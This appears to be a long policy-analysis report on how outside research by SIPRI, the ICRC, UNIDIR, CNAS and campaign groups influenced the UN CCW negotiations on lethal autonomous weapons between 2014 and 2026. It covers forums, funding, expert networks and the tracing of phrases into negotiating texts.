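The experts came closest to agreeing on an outright ban for software that keeps learning to recognise targets after launch. They agreed more readily on duties: users should understand the weapon and know the area and the movements of civilians around it, and armed forces should make clear who is responsible for what. Bruun proposed basing both the bans and the duties on "human agency", by which she meant people's ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. This would suit governments that disagree about particular weapons. But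 like "meaningful human control", the term is open to interpretation, because each government can decide what "reasonably" means.

Most participants were IHL lawyers, which is probably why they often mentioned ethical objections but seldom explained them. Bruun also warned that asking how to limit an imaginary weapon can make it seem normal, even to people who think nobody should build it.

### Which forum and what kind of agreement

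In September 2025 SIPRI shifted its focus from the content of rules to the politics of agreeing on them. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed state representatives from every UN regional group and people from non-governmental organisations. The interviews were confidential, which probably made diplomats more candid. But the paper does not give the number of interviews or identify which governments held which views, so readers cannot tell how common an opinion was.

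They found that officials consider much more than whether they want a treaty. Some would rather have a weak treaty that the major military powers join than a strong one that those powers ignore. Others objected to giving a few countries so much influence, particularly those with a poor record of respecting IHL. Foreign ministries tended to stress humanitarian risks, while defence ministries tended to stress military usefulness, so a country's position could depend on which ministry was in charge.

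Officials also disagreed about timing. Some feared that early rules would miss the most common uses of these weapons. Others thought that governments would act only after a highly visible disaster, as they had on cluster munitions after Israel used them in Lebanon in 2006. But they agreed that nobody should decide on the next step before the expert group's mandate ended in 2026.

Blanchard and Goussac compared four places where states could continue the work.

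| Forum | How it decides | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus | Expertise, and the military powers take part | One state can block a decision |
| UN General Assembly | Majority vote | Nearly all states belong, and it can discuss human rights and security | A vote can suggest more agreement than exists |
| Other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council | Depends on the body | Room for subjects the CCW leaves out | Unclear relation to the main talks |
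| Outside the UN | Participants choose | Freedom to design the process | Less legitimacy, and important states may stay away |

They also compared the kinds of agreement each could produce. Officials expected a treaty to have the greatest effect, but thought one unlikely soon. A political declaration would be quicker and could prepare the ground for a treaty, though governments might treat it as the end of the matter. States could also write a manual on how IHL applies to these weapons, like those on naval and cyber warfare. Lawyers would use it, but it might mostly reflect the practice of rich countries. A standing panel of experts could follow the technology and report to the UN. Officials thought states could agree on this fairly easily, partly because it would not bind anyone.

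Blanchard and Goussac drew three main conclusions. The public debate presents a simple choice for or against a treaty, but many states have more complicated views. States have enough common ground to make progress but lack political will and leadership. They may also be missing a chance to connect these talks with those on other military uses of AI.

The first conclusion has held up fairly well, since the parties found a course between a treaty and a non-binding text at the November 2026 review conference. The second is less convincing. The United States and Russia resisted binding rules there because they did not want them, and better leadership on the other side might not have changed their minds.

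### Software that recommends targets

Ekelhof pointed out in 2018 that the usual definitions of autonomous weapons leave out software that helps people choose targets. In June 2025 SIPRI published Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, which compares how autonomous weapons and such software affect the decision to use force and where each belongs in the targeting cycle.

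Many remote-controlled weapons need only an upgrade or a change of doctrine to fire by themselves. In 2021 the ICRC also described networks in which targeting software triggers a separate weapon. A rule that covers only the weapon could miss the software that chooses the target.

Diplomats tend to treat military AI and autonomous weapons as separate subjects. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI explicitly excludes autonomous weapons, and Blanchard and Goussac found that officials mainly wanted to avoid duplicating or contradicting work done elsewhere. The two researchers urged states to address the problem common to both subjects, which is the changing human role in decisions to use force.

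Some supporters of a treaty have good reason to resist merging the talks. They fear that merging them would mean admitting failure in Geneva, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be neglected within a much larger subject on which governments agree even less. States could avoid this by keeping the talks separate and using the same standards for human judgment in both. The evidence Puscas collected on training, workload and time applies to an officer approving a list of targets as well as to one supervising a weapon.

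### Recommending rules or comparing options

These studies differ in how prescriptive they are. The ICRC recommended binding rules and specified what they should prohibit. SIPRI described its 2021 study as a "mapping exercise" that did not prejudge the policy response, and Blanchard and Goussac wrote that their report "does not advocate a single solution".

The ICRC recommended rules partly because preparing the development of IHL has long been one of its tasks. It also thought waiting was dangerous, because weapons were becoming more mobile, searching for longer and attacking more kinds of targets, and without rules these changes could weaken the protection civilians already have. Proposals also have a practical advantage over lists of questions, which delegations can discuss indefinitely. A delegation that accepts, amends or rejects a ban on weapons that target people has to reveal its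 position.

SIPRI had different reasons for not making a recommendation. Its researchers had found that governments disagree about what IHL fundamentally requires, and a recommendation would have meant choosing one side's reading of the law. They also wanted to show governments options that the argument over a treaty had hidden. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard urged states to be as open as possible about their views so that they could find partners. If SIPRI had been known to favour one outcome, it might also have found it harder to get officials from all sides to talk in confidence.

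Comparing options is not neutral, however. SIPRI chose the two weapons that the experts in Stockholm would judge, and nobody could recall either one under jamming. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for its studies of 2021, 2024 and 2025, and the Netherlands chaired the expert group while SIPRI was working on the 2025 study. This does not show that the funders influenced the findings. But Blanchard and Goussac did make a substantial recommendation, that any state wanting an instrument, in whatever forum, should build on the group's rolling text.

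In *New analysis*, the campaign group Article 36 advises states with a military interest in these weapons to weigh the benefits of regulation against those of leaving them unregulated. FES, a German political foundation, predicted in a 2025 policy paper that the CCW would not agree to negotiate a binding instrument because some states would continue to block it. The prediction came true in November 2026.

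Outside organizations have a stronger case for recommending what an agreement should contain than where it should be negotiated. By 2021 the control measures were well known, and delegates needed someone to say which should be compulsory. The ICRC did this, and the Stockholm exercise then showed that the ICRC's proposals would meet the most resistance over soldiers as targets and the presence of civilians. The best forum depends on what particular governments will accept at a given time, so an outside institute can help more by finding out what they want than by choosing for them.

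## How the studies reached the delegations

For *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) interviewed ten diplomats from small states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Each was the only person at their country's Geneva mission who worked on disarmament. One said their government could not afford to fly in a single expert, let alone the eight that a large delegation might bring. Another had to read the expert group's whole report alone, while bigger delegations divided it among lawyers and engineers.

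Many diplomats at the Geneva talks had little time for long studies of targeting or interface design. Researchers therefore wrote short papers for particular meetings, spoke at those meetings and invited officials to workshops. Programmes and participant lists record much of this contact, but they seldom show what delegates learned.

### Papers and talks timed for the meetings

In November 2014 the CCW parties had to decide whether to continue discussing these weapons. That week Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, urged them to hold a second round of talks in 2015 and look more closely at technical questions. They also wrote the four-page guide for delegates to the second round, and CNAS presented its components of human control on the third day of that meeting.

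UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014) is the programme of a 75-minute briefing held during the lunch break on 16 October that year. A Swiss ambassador helped open the event and a Dutch disarmament diplomat closed it. Their governments were funding the project. In between, Richard Moyes of Article 36 had 15 minutes to present "meaningful human control over individual attacks". A researcher from the Norwegian Cyber Force then applied the idea to cyberweapons, and John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems.

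Delegates could hear an idea well before it appeared in print, as with UNIDIR's paper on accidents, which was not published until 2016. A publication date is therefore a poor guide to when a study could first have influenced anyone.

Moyes also wrote directly for delegates. Article 36 produced briefing papers for the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014, as UNIDIR noted at the time. Roff and Moyes prepared another, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, for the April 2016 meeting.

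The ICRC could file its papers as official documents, while think tanks and campaign groups generally had to distribute theirs themselves. One paper the ICRC filed was *The Element of Human Control*, dated 19 November 2018, two days before the parties' annual meeting. It had a UN document number and appeared alongside government papers, where any delegation preparing for the meeting would find it.

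Outside experts could also address the early meetings by invitation. The technical session in May 2014 opened with a debate between two roboticists, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Noel Sharkey doubted that autonomous weapons could reliably comply with the law, while Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech has argued that machines might one day obey it better than soldiers do. To widen the choice of speakers for the April 2015 meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated a list of women experts, sorted by field, whom governments could propose.

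### Workshops behind closed doors

Chatham House, a London policy institute, held a conference on autonomous military technology in February 2014. Under its rule, participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so officials could discuss ideas more freely. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Chatham House conference*, campaigners who attended called it a useful opportunity to explain their aims. The ICRC and UNIDIR each held an expert meeting the following month, before the CCW had discussed the subject. Monash University's *Second UNIDIR Expert Meeting on The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* dates UNIDIR's second meeting to 20 May, a few days after the first CCW meeting on the subject ended.

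The closest documented contact between a study and the people running the talks was at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, which SIPRI and the ICRC held for their joint report. Ljupco Jivan Gjorgjinski, the North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the expert group that year, took part. The group had met in March and met again in August, when it agreed on its 11 guiding principles. Gjorgjinski could have used what he heard in Stockholm at the August meeting, but the workshop's participant list does not show whether he did. The report came out in June 2020, after his year as chair.

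Governments also organised their own events. Austria held an online conference on human control on 15 and 16 September 2021, about a week before the expert group's next session. Acheson and Pytlak (2021) report in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* that the foreign ministry wanted the conference to contribute to the group's work.

UNIDIR held regional consultations between November 2024 and March 2025, while the expert group was negotiating its rolling text. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) draws on meetings in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore. Most participants were legal, policy and defence experts with links to governments, with a few scholars, and all spoke under the Chatham House Rule. In such meetings, researchers learn what officials think, and they then publish it for other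 delegations to read. UNIDIR used the same approach for military AI more broadly, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on regional consultations held in 2025.

### Who paid for the research

Governments with seats in the talks paid for many of the studies. CNAS relied on the MacArthur Foundation, a private American donor, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged in their primer. Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing paper with Moyes, had support from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that wants limits on autonomous weapons. The institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* puts the grant for her project at $136,918.

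| Research | Funders |
|---|---|
| UNIDIR's project of 2014 | Netherlands, Switzerland |
| CNAS papers of 2014 and 2015 | MacArthur Foundation |
| Roff's project on meaningful human control | Future of Life Institute |
| Ekelhof's targeting study of 2018 | Dutch defence and foreign ministries |
| SIPRI–ICRC report of 2020 | Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland |
| UNIDIR's security and technology programme in 2021 | Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Microsoft |

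The Netherlands paid for four of the six studies and had its own position, the "wider loop" of control. Ekelhof's "distributed control" fits that position well. The Dutch government may have chosen a researcher who already agreed with its position, or her interviews may have led her to that view. It is unclear from the published record which happened.

Other studies reached conclusions that did not suit their sponsors. SIPRI and the ICRC, partly with Dutch funding, concluded that work at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, which is awkward for the Dutch idea of a "wider loop". In 2017 UNIDIR criticised the Swiss definition of autonomous weapons as too loose, three years after Switzerland had helped pay for its first project on the subject. Microsoft, which sells technology to armed forces, could gain from a favourable view of military AI. But *Table-Top Exercises on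 the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021), which it sponsored, reported that technical experts commonly viewed AI as "highly brittle" in real-world conditions.

UNIDIR and SIPRI print notices saying that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that it does not necessarily reflect the funders' views. These notices are standard and prove little about editorial independence. The findings that went against sponsors are better evidence of it.

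Money probably has more effect on which questions researchers ask. The Dutch and Swiss governments paid for several studies of what human control means. Larry Lewis, whose employer works for the US Navy, asked how often people make deadly mistakes and whether machines could help. Both are reasonable questions, but a delegate who read only the studies of human control might assume that more human involvement is always safer.

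### The same people at several meetings

Ten of the 15 people UNIDIR thanked for taking part in its May 2014 meeting had also attended the one in March. Some of them were involved in the SIPRI–ICRC project five years later, along with people who had written other studies.

| Person | UNIDIR, May 2014 | SIPRI–ICRC project, 2019–20 | Another role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Moyes, Article 36 | Participant | Workshop participant | Wrote briefing papers for delegates |
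| Neil Davison, ICRC | Participant | Co-author of the report | Advised on UNIDIR's first paper |
| Maya Brehm | Participant | Peer reviewer | – |
| Merel Ekelhof | – | Workshop participant | Later wrote for UNIDIR |
| Larry Lewis, CNA | – | Workshop participant | Wrote *Redefining Human Control* |
| Pauline Warnotte | – | Workshop participant | Helped run UNIDIR's exercise in French |
| Ljupco Jivan Gjorgjinski | – | Workshop participant | Chaired the expert group in 2019 |

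The introduction to the joint SIPRI and ICRC report cites eight earlier non-governmental contributions on human control, all by the ICRC itself or by people and groups represented at the Stockholm workshop. The ICRC wrote three, and Ekelhof, Lewis and Moyes, who attended the workshop, wrote or co-wrote three more. The other two came from iPRAW and ICRAC, whose respective members Anja Dahlmann and Peter Asaro also attended.

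SIPRI naturally invited people who had written on the subject, and in 2019 there weren't many. They also disagreed, for example about whether human control was the aim or only a means. A delegate who finds the same distinction in five publications may mistake them for five independent sources, although the writers had discussed it together and read one another's drafts.

Peer review only partly reduces this risk. SIPRI and the ICRC named five reviewers, which is more open than many think tanks. Three had attended the workshop, Brehm had taken part in UNIDIR's 2014 meeting, and Kathleen Lawand was a senior ICRC lawyer. They were well qualified to find mistakes, but less likely to question assumptions the whole group shared, such as that the analysis should be built around human control.

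Some authors also worked for governments. Scharre had worked at the Pentagon before he joined CNAS, and Horowitz joined the Pentagon later. CNAS's page for their 2015 paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describes Horowitz as director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He led that office when the Defense Department revised the directive in January 2023.

His appointment meant that ideas from a think tank could reach US policy without passing through Geneva. It also gives other delegations some reason to read the CNAS papers as close to official American thinking, even though a private foundation paid for them. But the appointment came seven years after the primer, so it is not evidence that the government shaped what he wrote in 2015.

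### UNIDIR's digest for the expert group

In 2021, when the expert group had to produce recommendations, UNIDIR wrote a document to match its research to the group's agenda. Spazian and colleagues condensed 15 UNIDIR studies into nine pages to support the group's discussions. The digest cites the online exchange that delegations began on 28 June and appears in a catalogue that UNIDIR (2021) dated 28 July, so they finished it within about a month. The group's next session ran from 3 to 13 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2021).

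The digest covers six topics from the group's discussions: definitions, the characteristics of the weapons, the human element, accountability, ethics and legal reviews. For each, Spazian and colleagues summarised what delegations had said, with references to UN documents, and then listed UNIDIR's findings.

A delegate could put the findings on legal reviews, for instance, straight into a statement. They noted that delegations considered reviews of new weapons essential but saw serious difficulties in reviewing autonomous ones. Among other things, a reviewer would have to predict how the weapon will perform where armed forces intend to use it, model how it could fail, and check that test conditions resemble real ones. Existing test methods would need a major overhaul.

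Condensing research can change how certain it sounds. Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded flatly that machines performing every step of an attack without human control "are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". The digest added "in all likelihood", which made the claim more defensible.

The digest contains only UNIDIR's own findings, so a delegate who relied on it would not learn where other researchers disagreed. UNIDIR also chose the topics from the group's discussions, so if a later UN text resembles its work, the researchers may have been following the delegates rather than influencing them.

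### Producing knowledge about weapons that barely exist

In *Governing through Anticipatory Norms* (2022), Berenike Prem, an international relations scholar at the University of Bremen, examined how organisations doing this kind of work can persuade governments that a future problem needs rules now. Most earlier disarmament campaigns could point to victims, photographs and casualty figures, but there was almost no such evidence for autonomous weapons.

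Prem draws on practice theory, which explains institutions by what their members routinely do. She analysed the practices through which UNIDIR produces knowledge about future weapons and creates a demand for preventive action. *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, her post on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes two such practices. One is analogy, as when researchers use air-defence guns already in service to show what goes wrong between people and machines. The other is simulation, as in UNIDIR's table-top exercises, which gave officials specific situations to judge.

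Prem concluded that "de-science-fictionalising" the subject may do more to create new norms than futuristic scenarios do. Talk of "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the weapons seem distant, which helps governments that call regulation premature.

The early papers fit her account. In May 2014 UNIDIR complained that authors used the present tense to describe weapons that did not exist, leaving readers unsure what was real. A year later Scharre and colleagues told delegates that humanoid robots would probably remain science fiction, but simple autonomous weapons were already possible.

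A study of one institute can explain how it makes a subject seem real and urgent, but it cannot show that delegates changed their minds as a result, so Prem's "may" is appropriate. Her blog post also suggests a difficulty for UNIDIR. Opponents of a ban ask for more research before anyone acts, and she writes that uncertainty about when the weapons would arrive "has provided a pretext for inaction". Careful research tends to reveal more uncertainty. Persi Paoli and colleagues, for example, end their findings with a dozen open questions, from how to test a weapon's training data to whether a machine may make legal judgments, and a government that wanted to delay could cite any of them as a reason.

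### Who is missing from the research

Most of the studies that delegations received came from UNIDIR, CNAS, SIPRI and the ICRC, which are all based in Europe or the United States. Few of the authors worked at institutions in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Bhila argues that this kind of imbalance affects which subjects receive attention. Algorithmic bias is a central concern for many states in the global South, but he finds that it has remained marginal in the wider debate. UNIDIR published a paper on it in 2018, but the paper had much less effect on the talks than the work on human control.

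Dependence on outside experts worsens the imbalance. Bhila describes Western governments that work closely with their universities and pay for doctoral research. A small mission without such support can do little to check what a visiting expert tells it.

UNIDIR tried to reach delegations mainly through its regional exercises of 2020 and 2021. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the others. Persi Paoli and colleagues count 75 countries, but their appendix lists 71. The list includes 18 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, 15 in Africa and the Middle East and ten in the Asia–Pacific region. This is a much wider group than any earlier study had consulted, though it does not include China, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa.

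However, the participants did not choose the questions. UNIDIR used its existing model of the targeting process and four scenarios it had written, all set on land in a war between two states. According to Bhila, small states had repeatedly warned the expert group about the spread of these weapons and their use by non-state groups. An exercise about two regular armies barely addressed either concern. The 2024 and 2025 consultations answered the criticism better because their purpose was to collect regional views.

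Small states also developed their own expertise. The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, the usual blocs for developing countries, were too large and divided to draft detailed proposals, so some diplomats formed a smaller technical group, known by early 2024 as the Group of 15. One of Bhila's interviewees said the State of Palestine's only delegate argued so well that the United States sought informal meetings with her.

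Countries did not always base their positions on expertise. At one session Bhila asked a diplomat from a small state for their view of the discussions. The diplomat had thoughts but was "waiting to see what our partners think". Bhila took "partners" to mean China and Russia. Other interviewees told him that their governments sometimes kept quiet about autonomous weapons in return for support on trade and development.

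## Which ideas entered the negotiating texts

A phrase from a study can reach a UN document because a delegate read it or heard it at a briefing. It can also get there because both writers took it from an older treaty, or because anyone describing the problem would have chosen those words. Four kinds of evidence help to tell these cases apart:

1. The study, or a talk based on it, came before the text.
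2. The wording matches in some distinctive way, such as an unusual term or the same items in the same order.
3. A state or the chair cites the study.
4. No other source explains the match as well.

Nearly every idea in these talks meets the timing condition, because researchers had written about most of the subject before states agreed on anything. Searching for rival sources rules out far more ideas. The ICRC is a special case because it speaks in the expert group and submits papers to it. If its wording appears in a draft, its standing in the group may explain this better than its research does.

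| Idea | Early study | UN text | Best rival source | Evidence that a study mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that "select and engage" | Human Rights Watch, 2012; ICRC, 2014 | Rolling text, 2024–26 | US directive, 2012 | Weak |
| Control across the life cycle | ICRC, 2016 | 2018 report, 2019 principles | British paper, ordinary arms procurement | Weak |
| "Type and degree" of interaction | ICRC, 2018 | 2019 report | Ordinary usage | Moderate |
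| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | UNIDIR, 2014 | 2023 report | States' drafts, mine rules | Strong for the ICRC's 2021 position |
| User does not choose the specific target | SIPRI and ICRC, 2020 | Rolling text, July 2024, later removed | None | Very strong |
| Timely deactivation | ICRAC, 2014 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Mine rules, 1996 | Mixed |
| Predictability and reliability | UNIDIR, 2014 | Drafts of 2026, removed at the end | US and NATO principles for military AI | Moderate |
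| Training and clear interfaces | CNAS, 2015 | 2023 report, rolling text | US directive, 2012 | Weak |

### Weapons that select and engage

The rolling text describes an autonomous weapon by what it does without a person, as the ICRC did in 2014. Most of the wording is American, however. The terms "engage" and "operator" come from the US directive of November 2012, which covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The idea was already in circulation when the Pentagon published this definition. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity* two days earlier, and Blanchard and Goussac recount that it called for a ban on robots capable of selecting targets and delivering force without human input.

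At the start of 2025 the draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage a target", as Article 36 (2025) quoted it. The GGE on LAWS version of 18 December 2025 uses the wording "identify, select, and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists the chair's other changes, including "operator" in place of "user", which moved the draft a little closer to the directive.

Some delegations worried that "identify" would narrow the description of an autonomous weapon. If a crew has programmed a weapon to search for a certain kind of target, a government might argue that the crew, not the weapon, identified the target. To prevent this, the chair added a sentence saying that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Under the December wording, a Harpy counts as autonomous. UNIDIR had raised almost the same problem about the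 word "select" in 2017.

The group changed the description again in the last week of its mandate. On 4 September 2026, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair stated for the record that the group understood the words "is capable of" to govern the whole description. A weapon's intended purpose and main function therefore do not matter. Delegations had proposed both as tests, but the group adopted neither. This settles the case of the Harop, which fits the description even when its crew uses it under remote control.

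The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". In 2017, UNIDIR criticised a similar exception in the US directive because a commander could name a whole class of objects as the group. According to the chair, the 2026 exception covers only a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses within a "category or class of targets" still counts as autonomous. This reading closes the gap UNIDIR had pointed out, but the chair did not mention UNIDIR, and a careful lawyer could have found the same gap by reading the directive.

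### Stages of a weapon's life

The expert group's 2018 report lists the points at which people can influence a weapon: political direction before development; research, testing and certification; deployment and training; "use and abort"; and assessment after use. The chair that year, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, drew them as an arc that delegates called the "sunrise slide".

The ICRC wrote in 2016 that people can exercise control while a weapon is in development, when they activate it and while it operates. The list in the 2018 report is longer and looks much more like a defence ministry's process for buying equipment. The British paper on "touchpoints" from August 2018 matches that list more closely than any study does.

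In 2019 the group added one principle, (c), to the ten it had drafted the year before. Under this principle, human–machine interaction may take various forms and occur at "various stages of the life cycle" of a weapon. The amount needed depends on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The group adopted the principle in August, two months after its chair attended the SIPRI–ICRC workshop in Stockholm, which led to a similar conclusion.

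The timing suggests that the report by SIPRI and the ICRC may have had an influence, but American officials had long defended the word "appropriate" on the same grounds. The report is also an unlikely source for the part about stages, which it argued against because SIPRI and the ICRC thought delegations gave too little weight to the moment of use.

The evidence of borrowing is stronger for the phrase "type and degree". In its 2019 report, the group wanted more clarity about the "type and degree" of human–machine interaction that the law requires. Sixteen months earlier, the ICRC had given delegates its paper on ethics, which described meaningful control as the "type and degree of control" that preserves human agency and moral responsibility. The phrase is common enough that the group could have arrived at it independently. If delegates did take it from the ICRC, they changed "control" to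 "human–machine interaction".

Delegations tend to reuse wording they have already agreed on. Spazian and colleagues quote guiding principle (b), under which "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and principle (d), on operating weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Both phrases appear almost unchanged in the December 2025 text. The factors in principle (c) were still in the draft of September 2026. An outside study therefore has its best chance of affecting the wording before delegations agree on a first version. After that, any wording it proposes competes mainly with the wording of the group's own last report.

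### The limits of 2023, phrase by phrase

In May 2023 the group agreed on concrete limits for the first time. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train the operators. The group's report specifies geographical scope and also includes limits on scale. Each of these measures has several possible sources.

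| 2023 report | UNIDIR, 2014 | SIPRI and ICRC, 2020 | ICRC position, 2021 | CCW mine protocol, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Objects rather than people | Target type and profile | Types of target | Separate rules for anti-personnel mines |
| Duration | Limits on time | Duration | Duration | 30 and 120 days |
| Geographical scope | Limits on space | Area | Geographical scope | Marked and fenced perimeter |
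| Scale | – | Number and effects of munitions | Scale of use | – |
| Training and instructions for operators | – | Training | – | Training and military instructions |

UNIDIR raised three of the five items first, but it offered them as subjects to discuss and doubted that most of them would work. SIPRI and the ICRC covered all five in different words. The ICRC's position of May 2021 is closest to the 2023 report. In it, the ICRC asked for limits on types of target and then on "duration, geographical scope and scale of use", the same terms in the same order. The word "scale" most strongly suggests borrowing, because it is vague and a drafter starting afresh could easily have written "number of strikes" instead.

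The mine protocol is a weak candidate for the source of these limits. The CCW's parties had already accepted its rules on time limits and fenced perimeters, which probably made the new limits easier to accept. But a mine stays where someone put it, so the protocol has no equivalent to a limit on the geographical scope of a weapon that moves. Its rule that armed forces issue instructions and train their personnel does closely match the last item, which the ICRC's list lacks.

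States' papers are more plausible alternative sources. Between 2021 and 2023, governments on both sides of the argument put limits of this kind into their proposals, including the draft articles from the United States and five allies and the draft protocol from Argentina, the Philippines and others. The Pentagon's revised directive, issued in January 2023, four months before the group's report, also required autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame and geographic area that fit the commander's intentions. A delegate drafting in May 2023 would more likely have consulted these papers than a two-year-old ICRC statement.

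So the ICRC's position is the closest text and probably the original, and states passed on only part of it. Under the 2023 report, states should set the limits when necessary, whereas the ICRC wanted them for every autonomous weapon that a treaty did not ban. The report also omits the ICRC's suggestion of allowing only targets that are military by nature, its limits on situations of use, and its requirement of human supervision.

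### A passage the chair quoted

The clearest borrowing is in the rolling text of 26 July 2024, parts of which Article 36 (2024) reproduced to comment on them. According to one passage, an autonomous weapon strikes on the basis of a generalised "target profile", so that "the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The passage matches the ICRC's 2021 position word for word and ends with a closing quotation mark and a footnote. The idea goes back to the 2020 report, whose co-author Vincent Boulanin had said nearly the same thing at its launch.

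This passage meets every part of the test, but by December 2025 the chair had replaced it with a drier description of a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. The new text omitted the term "target profile" and the explanation of why these weapons are a problem, but still included the list of functions.

By 2025 delegates used another ICRC term, "critical functions", without needing to know where it came from. The chair also took it up in his own papers. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists his background paper on human judgement and control and "the critical functions of LAWS", and his "additional thoughts" on critical functions from 5 September 2025.

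Citations are much rarer in speeches. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains automatic transcripts of the expert group's last session. In one afternoon's debate on the human-control paragraphs, 12 speakers in a row, from Greece to Japan, gave detailed legal arguments without naming a study by UNIDIR, SIPRI or CNAS. The only expert work anyone cited was the ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, which Singapore used to argue that the law requires people to anticipate a weapon's effects but not to predict them perfectly.

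The only references found were one quotation in a chair's draft and one citation in 12 speeches, both of the ICRC. The sample is small, and diplomats rarely cite sources when they speak. The footnotes of governments' working papers would be a better place to count citations.

In the same debate, Pakistan's delegate argued that human beings "bound the geographic area", limit the duration, "set the target profile" and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. These are four of the controls on a weapon's parameters in the SIPRI–ICRC report, which the delegate did not cite. The delegate may have read the report, or may have picked up the list from five years of other people's statements.

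The schedule of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, shows that UNIDIR ran workshops for delegates from 8.30 to 10 on each of the session's first four mornings, using invented attacks and questions about IHL. In March, SIPRI and Canada's defence department had held a briefing on military procurement.

### Deactivation, learning and training

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 contains the fullest published list of measures from this period. The chair issued another version on 5 June 2026. The text then became part of the group's draft final report, which he circulated on 7 July and revised on 3 September.

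Under one of the December measures, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", that it has "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms", or both. The first option resembles the ICRC's 2021 request for "timely intervention and deactivation". The second is from the law on mines, since the 1996 protocol defines self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation one after another.

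Because the measure joins its requirements with "and/or", a loitering munition that nobody can call back would satisfy it by destroying itself after two hours. Delegates kept the part of the ICRC's proposal that engineers can build into a weapon. The ICRC had also asked for effective human supervision, which requires someone to watch the weapon, but the word "supervision" does not appear in the December text.

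Under another measure, a weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This fits both the ICRC's 2021 position and the 2024 SIPRI exercise, which had each singled out software that changes during an attack. But France had for some years described fully autonomous weapons partly by their ability to change their mission without human approval, and "mission parameters" sounds more like the French wording. The text also presents this only as a measure that states "should" take, not as a ban.

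Israel proposed weakening the text further to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful updates might happen within set limits without anyone's involvement at the time. On the last day, Türkiye recorded its understanding that a weapon may still act by itself within parameters a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself.

The CNAS primer's third component was design, testing and training. All three are in the December text, along with "understandable human-machine interfaces" and tests that include realistic simulations of use. But the 2012 US directive, on which the primer drew, already required all of this. In the December text, their purpose is to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", a term from the directive. CNAS may still have helped make these requirements familiar in Geneva.

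Under the December text, states should also reduce bias in data sets and automation bias. UNIDIR had written about both by 2018, and the group mentioned biased training data in its 2019 report. Peru welcomed both provisions as late as 3 September 2026. The provisions are short and general, but they bring a concern of many developing countries into the text.

### How predictability came and went

Predictability was among UNIDIR's eight parameters in 2014, and the ICRC devoted much of its 2019 technical paper to it. An earlier version of the rolling text asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. The December 2025 version left this wording out. Human Rights Watch quoted it in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) and asked the chair to restore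 it.

The July 2026 draft again included all four qualities, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed them among the provisions that states must keep. According to a UN transcript, a delegate at the final session welcomed them as a foundation for meaningful human control.

When the chair presented his revision on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept these terms as agreed terms of IHL or give them the same meaning. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had kept them because many delegations cared about them, and had added words to clarify what the terms required. He had also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it. That afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript, Chile complained that explainability no longer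 had the same place as the other terms.

A day later, the final version had no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not attribute each cut to a particular state. The remaining requirement, according to the chair's own summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances can be understood.

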